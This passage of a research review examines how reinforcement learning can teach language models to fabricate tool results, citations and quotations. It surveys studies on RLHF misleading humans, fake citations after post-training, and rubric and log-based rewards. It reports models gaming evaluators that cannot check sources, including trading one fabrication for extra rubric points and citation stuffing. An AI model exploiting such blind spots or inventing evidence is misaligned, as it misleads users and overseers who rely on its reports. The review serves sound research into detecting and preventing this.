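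The agent can avoid this problem if it can observe a state's reward from other states. Suppose there are two states, at most one of them corrupted, and the observed reward is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. If the agent can see each reward only from within that state, the true rewards might be (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1). If it sees (0, 1) from both states, the true rewards must be (0, 1), because any other pair would require both states to be corrupted. In general, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it from a state known to be uncorrupted, or by taking a majority vote over observations from more than twice as many states as could be corrupted.

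When a policy invents a result, the evidence for the attempt's high score comes from the attempt itself. A server log that the policy can't write to provides an independent check, but a vote among three judges doesn't if they all read the same forged transcript.

### What KG-R1's critic could have known

The published fabrication gives little support to the claim that the critic could not have recognised it. The invented reply names Barack Obama as a director of *Inception*, and that name is in the critic's input. The critic was a Qwen2.5-3B model, which may well encode the fact that Obama is a politician. If so, the critic had information that could expose the fabrication, whether or not it used it.

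How much such a model knows about less famous people is harder to say. In the revised paper, Qwen2.5-7B answered only 21.37 per cent of WebQSP questions and 16.63 per cent of CWQ questions correctly without the database. That is hard to reconcile with the 46.6 per cent that the first version reported for the smaller 3B model on WebQSP. Neither figure quite measures a model's ability to recognise a false answer, since rejecting Obama as the director of a film is much easier than naming the right director.

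The critic also learned to predict reward, not truth, so training pushed it to detect the absurd names only if they lowered the score, as they would under F1.

Distrusting odd replies would not have been reliable either. In one of the paper's examples from the finished system, the policy sends a query for the actors in the film *Madam Satan*. The printed reply refers to the film's running time instead and contains only the identifier "m.03kx9f2". This may be an error in the server or in the printed example, but it looks less like a proper answer than a neat invented list of actors would.

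### A test on the critic's internal states

The KG-R1 team could find out what its critic was able to distinguish by training a small classifier, usually called a probe, on the critic's internal states. At each token, the critic turns the text so far into a vector of numbers $h$. A value critic usually computes its prediction from the last such vector as $V = w \cdot h + b$, with learned weights $w$ and $b$. A linear probe uses the same vector with different weights, $u$ and $c$, to estimate the probability that a result is real:

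$$\Pr(\text{real}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u \cdot h + c)}}.$$

The team would collect transcripts from the PPO policy and use the server's log to label each result as real or invented. It would then feed the transcripts to the saved critic and record the vector at the end of each result. The probe would be trained on some questions and tested on others, because it could otherwise memorise which answers were fake. With 500 real and 500 invented results in the test set, the standard error of the probe's accuracy is at most 1.6 percentage points.

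The invented results should include absurd ones, plausible but wrong ones, and ones that match the database. If the policy didn't produce enough of each, the team could make more by editing names in real replies, although edited text may contain clues that the policy's own writing doesn't. When an invented result is identical to the real reply and follows the same text, the critic's vector is the same for both, so the probe must score 50 per cent on such pairs. A higher score would mean that the paired texts differed in some way that revealed the answer, such as their spacing.

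The team would compare the probe's accuracy with that of the best cut-off on the value prediction $V$ alone. The probe should do at least about as well, because it could copy the critic's weights.

| Probe separates them | Value prediction separates them | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The critic could tell them apart, and its predictions reflected this |
| Yes | No | The critic had the information but did not use it, or both kinds earned the same reward |
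| No | No | The information was missing from the text, or this critic did not extract it |

For the middle row, the team would also need the average reward that followed each kind of result. If the averages differed, the critic had failed to learn a difference that was present in its training data, and more training might fix that. If they were the same, the critic was right to treat the results alike, and the team should look at the reward function.

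For the last row, the team could give the same transcripts to a larger model. If a classifier has accuracy $a$ on a balanced test, the distance is at least $2a - 1$, apart from sampling error. If the larger model reached 80 per cent, the distance would be at least 0.6, and the claim that the texts could not be told apart would be false. If the larger model also failed, that would not prove the claim, because a better classifier might still exist.

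A successful probe can also mislead. It may rely on invented replies being shorter or lacking identifiers, so the team should compare it with a classifier that sees only such surface features. Running the same probe on Qwen2.5-3B before its training as a critic would show whether the information was already there. The team could then shift the critic's vectors in an earlier layer along the direction the probe uses and see whether the predicted reward changes. If it doesn't, the critic probably wasn't using that information, even though the probe could detect it.

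## Evidence from reward models, judges and released models

Experiments in which a reward model or judge sets the reward can test whether a policy learns to write false evidence because it scores well. They can do so more directly than KG-R1, whose critic did not set the reward.

### A reward model without the story

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's wrong answers harder for people to catch. They compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks with known correct answers.

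The reading task used the QuALITY dataset. Each question concerns a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and the policy has to choose one of two answers and argue for it. The team first trained the policy, Llama-2-7B, to imitate example arguments, then trained it with PPO against one of two reward models. The task-specific reward model was trained to imitate people's verdicts on arguments in this kind of task. The general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two chatbots' responses.

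In the programming task, another model wrote Python programs for problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct if it passed all of them, but the training reward required passing only the two simplest. This reward was a fixed rule, not a learned evaluator. The team chose this rule to imitate human checkers, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

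People then judged the outputs without knowing which model had written them. For reading, 35 evaluators had the passage and three minutes per question, which is far too little time to read 5,000 tokens carefully. For programming, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The table compares their judgements of outputs from before and after training.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
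|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs people approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any column. In the first column, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. In programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become lazier there.

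The reading model made up evidence for its answers both before and after reinforcement learning. The starting model's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while evaluators found the trained model's more convincing. On a question about funding open-access journals, the trained model supplied quotations full of economic figures, which Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated. The evaluator agreed with the wrong answer because the "statement and statistics" supported it. The paper does not count fabrications, so it can't show that training made them more frequent.

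In a control experiment, the team repeated the training with a perfect reward, given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Correctness increased, and people's acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. Because the runs were meant to differ only in the reward, this is good evidence that the imperfect rewards caused at least part of the increase in persuasive wrong answers.

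Other researchers later inspected the project's code and found that the reward models received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but never the story. The reward models could therefore score a quotation on how plausible it sounded, but not on whether it was in the text. This is the missing-input problem from the previous section, and it changes how the reading results should be interpreted.

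The policy also lacked most of the story, because the code cut each passage to 482 tokens before training. The researchers used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough to settle the question, and it judged that 88.6 per cent of the training passages and 86.4 per cent of the validation passages did not. Training therefore had little chance of making the policy more accurate, and persuasive writing was one of the few ways left to raise the reward.

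The researchers then re-ran the reading experiment with the general reward model. The original setup gave a similar result, with the reward rising while accuracy fell slightly. The trained policies chose the same letter in about 98 per cent of their answers, whatever the question. Next, the researchers gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. The new prompts also described a checker that marks whether each quotation matches the story. With these changes, the reward and accuracy rose together, and accuracy ended above 70 per cent.

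A further run used the new model and prompts but left out the story. Accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing story therefore explains why the policy learned so little, but the older model or its prompts must have contributed to the fall in accuracy in the original experiment.

Wen and colleagues replied that the reward models' flaws were deliberate. They said a reward model without the article was meant to represent human judges, who often have no time to check a long article. They also pointed out that common training libraries shorten inputs, and that they had never prompted the policy to deceive or directly rewarded deception. An appendix table in their paper lists the task-specific reward model's inputs without the passage, but the paper does not discuss this choice or its consequences.

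The human results still stand, because the re-examination did not repeat the human evaluation or dispute that people accepted more wrong answers. The programming results also look more reliable than the reading results, but about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and the 384-token limit on programs may have favoured dense code that people find hard to read. The researchers who re-examined the work said they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

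The reward model scored quotations without seeing the source text, and after training against it, the policy's invented evidence convinced more people. A careful developer would show the reward model the source, so this flaw weakens the claim that this happens under standard RLHF. However, it makes the experiment more relevant to what happens when an evaluator *cannot* check a claim.

### Fake citations before and after post-training

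A model without tools can also fabricate a source by citing a paper or court case that doesn't exist. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) measured how this changes during *post-training*, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant. Naboulsi pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data.

The 900 questions cover US federal case law, academic papers and medicine. In each field, 100 questions ask for well-known sources and 100 for real but rarely cited ones. Another 100 have no correct source, so any citation is wrong. Naboulsi searched publication and case-law databases to make sure no matching work existed.

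Twelve models answered every question, four successive versions from each of three families. The first version is the base model. The second has had *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and the third has also trained on pairs of answers in which one was marked as better. The fourth is the finished release. In two of the families, the final training stage was reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify.

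Each question came with four prompts. One was neutral, one asked for at least two citations, one told the model that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing, and one asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources. This gave 43,200 answers. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one fabricated citation.

#### The rise during post-training

On the obscure but real questions, the estimated share of fabricated answers rose from 4.8 per cent for base models to 56.7 per cent for finished ones. These figures exaggerate how honest base models are, because a model that rarely cites anything has few chances to fabricate a citation. The base version of OLMo-2, one of the families, gave a citation in only 5.3 per cent of its answers, compared with 76.3 per cent for its finished version.

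Compared with the base models, the odds of a fabricated answer were about 10 times higher after supervised fine-tuning and about 17 times higher after each of the two later stages. On a logarithmic scale, four fifths of the increase therefore came before the models trained on any preferences or rewards, which counts against an explanation based on rewards. Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to write in the style of a well-sourced answer without teaching it the sources. People may have chosen the example answers partly because they looked well sourced, but that would be a different mechanism from a policy learning what a reward model scores highly.

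Naboulsi had also predicted that, if rewards encourage fabrication, it would rise fastest on questions about obscure sources, which a model is unlikely to remember but a reader would expect to exist. Instead, fabrication rose about as fast on those questions as on questions about well-known sources, and the small difference could easily have been due to chance.

With twelve models, the study had only a 73 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the target size. Naboulsi then added three models, which raised this chance to 83 per cent, but the effect still didn't appear, and the estimate was now slightly in the opposite direction. This counts against the specific prediction, but a reward could also encourage citations on every kind of question, which would produce a general rise like the one in the data.

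#### Asking for sources

The study's strongest result comes from changing only the prompt. The table gives the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation.

| Models | Neutral prompt | Asked for citations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, original twelve | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained, original twelve | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |
| Base, all fifteen | 11.9% | 10.1% | −1.8 points |
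| Post-trained, all fifteen | 35.2% | 74.9% | +39.8 points |

The request raised fabrication by 47.8 percentage points more in post-trained models than in base models, or by 41.5 points more when all fifteen models are included. The drop among base models is less reliable than the rise among post-trained models. Fabrication in Qwen2.5-72B, the one base model added later, rose from 47.8 to 71.7 per cent, much as it did in post-trained models, and Naboulsi does not know why.

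Longer answers have room for more citations, so length alone might explain some of the increase. A prompt that asked for a longer answer tests this. Among post-trained models, asking for citations produced 28.4 points more fabrication than asking for length did. The difference was 12.6 points in the registered analysis, which accepted every citation that the databases seemed to confirm. But when Naboulsi checked 20 of these by hand, only 12 were right. The 28.4-point figure comes from a corrected analysis that rechecked 6,852 of the doubtful ones. In both analyses, asking for citations increased fabrication beyond the effect of making answers longer.

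Part of the increase follows simply from the number of citations. If each citation independently has a chance $q$ of being fabricated, an answer with $n$ citations contains at least one fabrication with probability

$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

With $q = 0.4$, the chance of at least one fabricated citation is 40 per cent for one citation, 64 per cent for two and 78 per cent for three. A model that cites more could therefore appear to fabricate far more, even if each citation is no more likely to be fabricated. When Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations in the analysis of all fifteen models, the odds ratio for the difference between post-trained and base models fell from 6.75 to 2.28. Much of the difference came from citing more, but some remained after the adjustment.

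The result could also arise without any reward for fabrication. Post-trained models are better at following instructions, and a model that follows an instruction to cite sources it doesn't know will make some up. The effect of the prompt that invited models to admit uncertainty is consistent with this explanation: it cut the share of answers with any citation from 67.7 to 31.9 per cent over all twelve models. The length comparison can't rule this explanation out, because the longer-answer prompt contained no instruction to cite anything.

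Naboulsi's answer to the question in the title is "possibly, but not proven". The study compares models that others had trained and does not change any rewards, so it cannot show that a reward caused the fabrication. Naboulsi contrasts it with work by Qi and colleagues (2026), who intervened in training by running reinforcement learning on 80 environments they had identified as easy to exploit. The resulting policy misbehaved far outside those environments. This supports the general idea that rewards can train models to misbehave, but the experiment did not involve citations.

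#### How well the study could recognise a fake

The study itself relied on a learned evaluator, a language model with web search, to decide the status of 31,980 citations that the databases had not confirmed. In a hand-checked sample of 150 citations, selected to include many fakes, the pipeline found 78 per cent of the fabricated ones, and 78 per cent of those it called fabricated were fabricated. Naboulsi alone labelled the samples, so nobody knows how often a second annotator would have disagreed.

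The judge's standards also shifted during the run. It labelled 37 per cent of the first 16,500 citations as fabricated but 49 per cent of the next 7,500, although the two batches contained much the same mix of material. Naboulsi found no sign that the shift affected some stages of training more than others, so the comparisons between models are more trustworthy than the exact percentages. The shift also matters to anyone who plans to use such a judge as a reward, because it happened even though no policy was training against the judge.

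Naboulsi trained a linear probe on the internal states of Tülu-3-8B, one of the finished models, to separate real citations from fabricated ones. This resembles the probe proposed for KG-R1's critic, but it was trained on a policy. Performance was measured as the chance that the probe gives a random fabricated citation a higher fabrication score than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe reached 0.886 on questions it had not trained on. A probe trained on general true and false statements reached only 0.434 on the same task.

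Wen and colleagues had a similar failure. A type of probe that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code did little better than chance on their own models. A developer who wants to use a probe against fabrication should probably train it on the same kind of fabrication. Naboulsi's result also makes it more plausible that a critic built from a similar language model contains usable information about fabrication, though we can't infer from it what KG-R1's critic contained.

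### What evaluators reward in a citation

A reward can encourage fake citations only if the evaluator scores answers more highly for having them. Naboulsi tested a simple automatic evaluator that had no information about whether a source existed. It used four surface features: the number of citations, whether their format was standard, and how plausible the authors and the venues looked. After training on answers from the Tülu-3 models, it compared 3,600 pairs of OLMo-2 answers, each with one from the base model and one from the finished version. It scored the finished model's answer higher in 86 per cent of pairs.

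That preference came almost entirely from citation counts. It fell to 51.6 per cent in pairs where both answers had the same number of citations. Naboulsi concludes that such an evaluator rewards quantity, and that the study does not show that convincing details fool it.

The second half of that conclusion is hard to test with these data. Of the 904 pairs with equal counts, 856 were exact ties. The finished model gave no citation in about 850 of its answers, and the base model almost never cited anything, so most of the ties were probably pairs with no citations, where plausible authors and venues could not have affected the score. In the other 48 pairs, the evaluator chose the finished model 38 times. This group is too small and unusual to show much, but the result leaves open the possibility that convincing details also matter.

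The 86 per cent figure is also weak evidence about how actual reward models behave. Half of the evaluator's training answers came from post-trained models and half from base models, and it probably learned its preference from that division. If so, the result shows that the surface differences between the two kinds of answer in one model family carry over to another, but not that people, or reward models trained on their votes, have the same preference.

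*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected people's votes on answers from chatbots with web search. Each user asked a question, read answers from two anonymous models and could vote for the better one. Over seven weeks, the site recorded 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes covering 13 models.

They analysed the votes with a Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies many reward models. It gives each chatbot a strength $\theta$ and adds a term for some feature of the answers, such as the number of citations:

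$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B + \beta\,\Delta x)}}.$$

Here $\Delta x$ is the normalised difference in that feature between the two answers, and $\beta$ measures how strongly the feature is associated with winning. For the number of citations, $\beta$ was 0.209, so if two chatbots are equally strong, a $\Delta x$ of one raises the chance of winning from 50 to about 55 per cent.

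To see whether the content of the citations mattered, the team fetched the web pages cited in about 800 conversations. A language model then labelled each citation as supporting its claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. In the example of two equally strong chatbots, these correspond to a 57.2 and a 56.7 per cent chance of winning. The coefficient for contradicting citations was not significantly different from zero.

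Users therefore seem to have given almost as much credit for a citation that did not support its claim as for one that did. That would make sense if they seldom opened the links, but the study did not record whether they did. A reward model trained on these votes could learn to score citations the same way. Miroyan and colleagues suggest using the data to train reward models, possibly combined with objective measures of whether citations support their claims. If those measures are left out, a policy could raise its reward by adding links without finding better evidence.

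These results are correlations, as Miroyan and colleagues stress. Chatbots that cite more may also search more thoroughly, and users may have voted for the thoroughness. The irrelevant citations also pointed to pages that the team could fetch, so the study provides little evidence about references to pages that don't exist. A cleaner test is to add an invented reference to an otherwise unchanged answer and see whether a judge scores it higher, since any difference must then come from the reference. Neither *Search Arena* nor Naboulsi's comparison isolates the reference, so both are consistent with the claim that evaluators reward fake sources but don't establish it.

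### A judge with a checklist

Some developers give the judge a *rubric*, a list of specific requirements that an answer either meets or fails. *Learning to Learn from Context* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used rubrics to train a 35-billion-parameter model to answer questions from long documents. Each question had at least seven requirements, some of which could concern made-up content. A much larger language model judged each requirement separately, and the reward was the share that passed. The training algorithm was GSPO, which, like the related GRPO, has no value critic.

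Reinforcement learning raised the share of tasks that the model fully completed on the benchmark CL-bench from 22.8 to 24.6 per cent, and the median answer length from 1,492 to 2,569 tokens. The trained model failed more often on requirements to avoid hallucination, meaning content without support in the document. The paper gives a figure of "about 2%" but does not make clear whether this is the increase or the new failure rate. It suggests that the model wrote more to satisfy more requirements and made up some of the extra material.

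The way the reward is calculated makes this plausible. Suppose a question has eight requirements, and the first draft of an answer passes five, including the one against made-up content. Its reward is 5/8, or 0.625. A longer draft passes two more requirements but fails the one against made-up content because it includes an invented detail. It passes six in total, so the reward rises to 0.75 even though the judge recognised and penalised the fabrication.

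Unlike in the other cases, a better judge wouldn't help here, because the problem is how the reward combines the judge's verdicts. The policy can trade one failure for two successes, even if the developer thinks no number of extra details can make up for an invented one.

The team tried two other rewards. The first gave half the weight to the share of requirements passed and half to passing all of them. In the example, both drafts fail at least one requirement, so they earn nothing from the second half. The draft with the invented detail still gets the higher reward, 0.38 against 0.31. The invention would be penalised heavily only if the answer passed every other requirement, in which case the reward would fall from 1 to 0.44. The model trained with this reward scored 22.8 per cent on the benchmark, no better than before reinforcement learning.

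The second alternative, which reduced the reward for long outputs, shortened the median answer to 1,754 tokens, but the score fell to 20.9 per cent. The paper does not report how often either version hallucinated, so it is unclear whether the shorter answers contained fewer fabrications.

*Learning to Learn from Context* offers better evidence about cause than a comparison of finished models, because it measured the same model before and after a single stage of training with a known reward. But the change was small, and the paper reports no repeated runs to show how much the failure rate varies by chance. It also lacks a comparison that would separate the effect of this reward from the effect of reinforcement learning in general. The result is therefore consistent with the reward encouraging fabrication, and the longer answers suggest how, but it doesn't prove that the reward was the cause.

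### Invented claims in released models

Users have reported similar behaviour in released models. OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini with large-scale reinforcement learning, according to their system card, and both can browse the web and run Python while they reason. After o3's release, Zvi Mowshowitz collected complaints about it in *o3 Is a Lying Liar*. One user, Peter Wildeford, reported that o3 had clearly invented facts three times in about ten hours of use, including one in an email it had drafted for him to send.

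This evidence is weak because it comes from one person's recollection, and he had no reason to count the times o3 was right. It also concerns invented facts, and nothing in the report shows that o3 invented a tool result. Without a log of the tool calls, an invented fact can be hard to tell from an invented tool result, because a reader may assume that a precise figure came from a page the model visited. OpenAI has since retired both models, so the reports are not evidence of how current systems behave.

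Better measurements exist for legal research. Naboulsi cites Magesh and colleagues (2025), who found that commercial tools that search a database of case law before answering still hallucinated between 17 and 33 per cent of the time.

Neither observation can establish the cause, because a released model has been through several kinds of training and outsiders usually don't know what its evaluators rewarded or could see. A developer with the intermediate versions could learn much more by training two copies of one version, with rewards that differ only in whether the evaluator receives the tool log, and counting the invented results from each.

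## Rewards that check claims against their sources

An evaluator that receives the tool log can tell whether a lookup took place, but the policy can still misreport what the lookup found. Developers can add further checks to the reward. The table lists four, roughly from the least to the most resource-intensive.

| What the check establishes | What the developer needs | Fabrication that still passes |
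|---|---|---|
| The result is in the tool's log | A record that the policy can't write to | A false account of a real result |
| The cited source exists | A catalogue of sources, or the log | A real source cited for something it doesn't contain |
| The source supports the claim | The source's text and a judge to read it | A quotation out of context, or a falsehood that the source repeats |
| The claim is true | Independent evidence | A claim that the evidence doesn't cover |

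A claim can pass a later check and still fail an earlier one. A policy that correctly guesses the director of *Inception* but cites an invented page would pass a truth check, so a truth check alone won't produce honest sourcing.

### Scoring retrieval from the log

The simplest check doesn't require a judge. For example, if KG-R1's program computes the retrieval bonus from the server's log, a block that the policy invented earns no bonus. More generally, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, explains that a reward computed from a summary of the work can credit work that the agent never did. The survey therefore distinguishes two things that a reward has to get right: what the agent actually ran and whether its evidence is sound.

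 The survey therefore separates two things that a reward has to get right: what the agent actually ran, and whether its evidence holds up.

Even if the bonus is based on the log, a policy that invents a result and then guesses correctly still earns one point for the answer. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) prevents this in a different setting. Its policy writes a tool, and a second model tries to answer test questions with it. An answer counts only if the second model called the tool successfully and the output was right, so answering from memory earns nothing.

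If KG-R1 used the same rule, the expected reward would be $2s$ for an honest policy whose lookups succeed with probability $s$, and 0 for one that invents its results. But an honest guess after a failed search would also earn nothing.

A policy could meet a loose version of this rule by looking up any fact about the film and then answering from memory. Requiring the answer itself to appear in the server's replies would prevent that. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes a similar problem in programming tasks. A language model judges whether the agent went through repeated rounds of fixing and retrying, and the agent can mislead it by running the same test command several times. The remedy is a set of fixed rules that detect such patterns in the tool calls. Each step gets −1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, so the policy can't collect reward by making many harmless calls.

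The log also doesn't stop a policy from gathering or listing too much in the hope that something is right. *ToolOmni* (2026) trains a policy to find suitable tools in a large collection, with the retrieval reward

$$R_{\text{ret}} = \alpha_1 r_{\text{format}} + \alpha_2\, r_{\text{recall}}\, r_{\text{use}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{recall}}$ is the share of the needed tools that the policy retrieved, and $r_{\text{use}}$ is the share of the retrieved tools that it kept in its final selection. A policy that retrieves the one needed tool and four useless ones scores $1 \times 1/5$ if it keeps only the needed tool, but $1 \times 1$ if it keeps all five. The product discourages surplus searching, but something else has to penalise keeping useless tools, as an F1 score does for surplus content in answers.

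### Checking that a cited source exists

In *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, Su, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained one agent to review machine learning papers and another to write authors' replies to reviews. Both started from a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters and could search a local index of 593,092 computer science papers. The training program checks each entry in the agent's reference list against the search log, and an entry passes only if its title and identifier match a paper that the search tool returned. This is stricter than checking that the paper exists, because a real paper that the agent remembered but didn't retrieve fails.

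The reward is a sum:

$$r = r_{\text{similarity}} + r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{tool}} + r_{\text{inline}} + r_{\text{fact}}.$$

The first term comes from a reward model that compares the text, minus its references, to a human-written text. Its raw score $s$ becomes $2\tanh(s/10)$, which lies between −2 and 2. The format term rewards the right sections and length, and the tool term gives +1 for a moderate number of searches and −1 for none. The inline term gives +1 if the citations in the text match the reference list and −1 if they don't, with deductions for duplicates and citation stuffing. The term $r_{\text{fact}}$ is −1 for the whole attempt if even one reference fails the log check.

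The average of $r_{\text{fact}}$ rose from −0.82 to 0.86 for reviews and from −0.70 to 0.86 for replies. The paper states only the penalty, but averages this high imply a reward, probably +1, for a list in which the agent had retrieved every reference. If so, the share of reviews with such a list rose from about 9 to 93 per cent.

An agent could hardly make up for the penalty elsewhere. Under the same assumption, it loses two points for one bad reference. To recover them through similarity, the trained reviewer's raw score would have to rise from about −0.9 to about 15, which is one and a half standard deviations above the scoring model's mean. The checklist reward in *Learning to Learn from Context* made it much easier to offset a penalty this way.

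The paper's main text has no ablation of the penalty, so some of the improvement could come from the other reward terms. The training curves give some indirect evidence that the penalty contributed. The format, tool and inline terms made most of their gains within the first 100 updates, while $r_{\text{fact}}$ kept rising for most of the roughly 800-update run. This is consistent with a policy that was still learning from the penalty after it had mastered the formatting.

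Su and colleagues also claim to beat the best commercial model by more than 1.5 points on both citation measures, but their tables show leads of 1.32 and 1.16 on reviews, and 1.56 and 0.44 on replies. The commercial models' low scores don't measure how often those models fabricate citations, because a model that cites a well-known paper from memory fails the check even if the citation is entirely correct.

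Human preferences barely reflected the difference. Annotators preferred the trained reviewer's output to a human-written review in 85 per cent of comparisons, against 80 per cent for the untrained model and 90 per cent for GPT-5.2, whose references failed the log check far more often. All the published rates are multiples of five per cent, as they would be with 20 comparisons per model, so a five-point gap may come from a single comparison.

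Matching titles against a log takes very little computation once the index exists, but the index limits what the agent can cite. A wider search for each source would remove that limit but introduce errors like those of Naboulsi's automatic pipeline. Neither method catches an agent that retrieves a real paper and attributes an invented finding to it. Su and colleagues report that fabricated or misattributed citations still occur occasionally.

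### Forcing quotations to be exact

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, built an early system that could not fabricate quotations. Their 280-billion-parameter model, GopherCite, receives web pages that Google finds for the question, then writes an answer, a page title and a supporting quotation. Inside the quotation markers, the sampler allows only text that matches a passage in the retrieved page. Without this constraint, about 75 per cent of the model's quotations were exact after supervised training.

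GopherCite's reinforcement learning used advantage actor-critic, which trains a value critic, as PPO does. The sampler enforces the guarantee that quotes are verbatim, so the guarantee doesn't depend on what the critic can recognise.

Whether the quotation supports the answer is harder to determine, and the team left this to human raters. They compared pairs of answers and marked whether each was plausible and whether its quotation supported it. The team then trained a reward model on 33,242 rated pairs. The model was given the quotation but not the rest of the page, because the team wanted it to have the same information as a user. It could therefore learn to reject an irrelevant quotation, but it could not detect when the claim was retracted in the next sentence on the page.

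Reinforcement learning raised the share of first answers that raters found both plausible and supported. The share rose from 50.4 to 60.9 per cent on a set of short factual questions, and from 36.4 to 46.3 per cent on questions that needed explanations. Sampling many answers and keeping the one with the highest reward worked better, reaching 80 per cent on the short questions and 67 per cent on the others. The 80 per cent result came from the model without reinforcement learning.

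A true quotation can still mislead. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3 per cent of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2 per cent truthful and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted an article on the company's slogan. They point out that requiring a quotation made this worse, because few pages state that Red Bull does not cause wings to grow, so the model could find little to quote for a truthful answer. They also warn of cherry-picking, such as citing one study when several others failed to replicate it. They suggest adding a second agent that searches for quotations against the claim, but did not test one.

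### Checking that the source supports the claim

GopherCite supports each answer with one quotation, but a search agent's answer may depend on a chain of facts from several pages. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv et al., 2026, accepted at ACL) introduces a reward for such chains called Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR).

Suppose a question asks for the birthplace of the director of a certain prize-winning film. Before training, a language model splits the question into requirements: film A won the prize, person B directed film A, and person B was born in city C. The agent has to find A and B to find C. CaRR then checks the agent's final response in three steps.

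1. A judge, DeepSeek-v3.2, looks for the names of A, B and C. A requirement goes forward only if the response names everything in it.
2. The program collects the text that the agent retrieved from the pages it cites, and the judge decides whether that text supports each requirement with the names filled in. An address that the agent never retrieved contributes no text, so an invented source can't support anything.
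3. The program keeps only the supported requirements that connect to the final answer through shared names. This excludes a well-sourced fact about some other prize-winning film.

The rubric score is the number of requirements kept, divided by the total. The reward for attempt $i$ combines it with the correctness of the answer:

$$R_i = (1-\alpha)\,O_i + \alpha\, O_i\, \hat C_i.$$

Here $O_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\hat C_i$ is the rubric score divided by the best score in the group. With $\alpha$ set to 0.3, a wrong answer earns 0, a correct answer with no support earns 0.7, and a correct answer with the best support in the group earns 1.

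A lucky guess with invented citations therefore still earns most of the reward. In a group of four attempts with rewards of 1, 0.7, 0 and 0, GRPO gives the unsupported correct answer, which scored 0.7, an advantage of +0.63, so training makes it more likely. Its advantage becomes negative only when enough of the other attempts are correct and better supported. CaRR therefore does little to discourage fabricated sources for correct answers on hard questions, where most attempts fail.

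Zhang and colleagues compared this reward with plain GRPO, which rewarded only the correctness of the answer. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly on four benchmarks for search agents. Each attempt could use up to 128,000 tokens, twice the limit in training.

| Benchmark | 4B, answer only | 4B, CaRR | 30B, answer only | 30B, CaRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 14.7 | 17.5 | 18.9 | 24.8 |
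| BrowseComp-ZH | 17.5 | 24.7 | 26.1 | 33.3 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 41.3 | 54.0 | 52.0 | 57.7 |
| GAIA | 41.1 | 50.2 | 51.1 | 56.3 |

The average gain was 8.0 points for the smaller model and 6.0 for the larger. At the training length it was 5.1 and 2.6.

The team also counted supported requirements, a measure more directly relevant to fabrication, on BrowseComp questions that all versions of the 30B agent could finish within the training length. These questions had 10.1 requirements on average. Before reinforcement learning, the agent named the entities for 8.0 of them and had cited support for 6.2. Training on answers alone reduced these to 7.5 and 5.3, while training with CaRR raised them to 8.2 and 6.6. The share of named requirements without support rose from 22 per cent to 29 per cent with the answer-only reward and fell to 20 per cent with CaRR. An unsupported statement may not be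 invented, since the agent may have seen the fact on a page it didn't cite. Even so, this is fairly good evidence that a reward for answers alone weakens sourcing and that a reward for support can reverse the effect.

The ablations on the 4B agent show how much depends on the details. The scores below are averages over the four benchmarks.

| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 30.3 |
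| Answer only | 28.7 |
| CaRR, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 30.8 |
| CaRR, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 36.6 |
| CaRR, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 32.4 |
| $\alpha = 0.3$, without the naming step | 34.3 |
| $\alpha = 0.3$, without the connection step | 31.9 |
| $\alpha = 0.3$, rubric score for wrong answers too | 27.1 |

Without the connection step, the agent learned to satisfy each requirement with an entity that fitted it but had nothing to do with the answer. This is trivial citation, since the cited pages supported every claim but did not help establish the answer. The team also limited the agent to 20 cited pages to keep it from citing everything it could find.

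The case in the last row is worse than having no rubric. If all the attempts in a group are wrong, the standard version gives them all 0 and GRPO learns nothing from them. If wrong answers can earn rubric points, the best-documented wrong answer gets a positive advantage, and training reinforces it.

CaRR counts only the requirements in its list. An agent that satisfies them all can add an invented detail without losing reward, because CaRR doesn't check the rest of the response for unsupported claims.

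### Comparing claims with independent evidence

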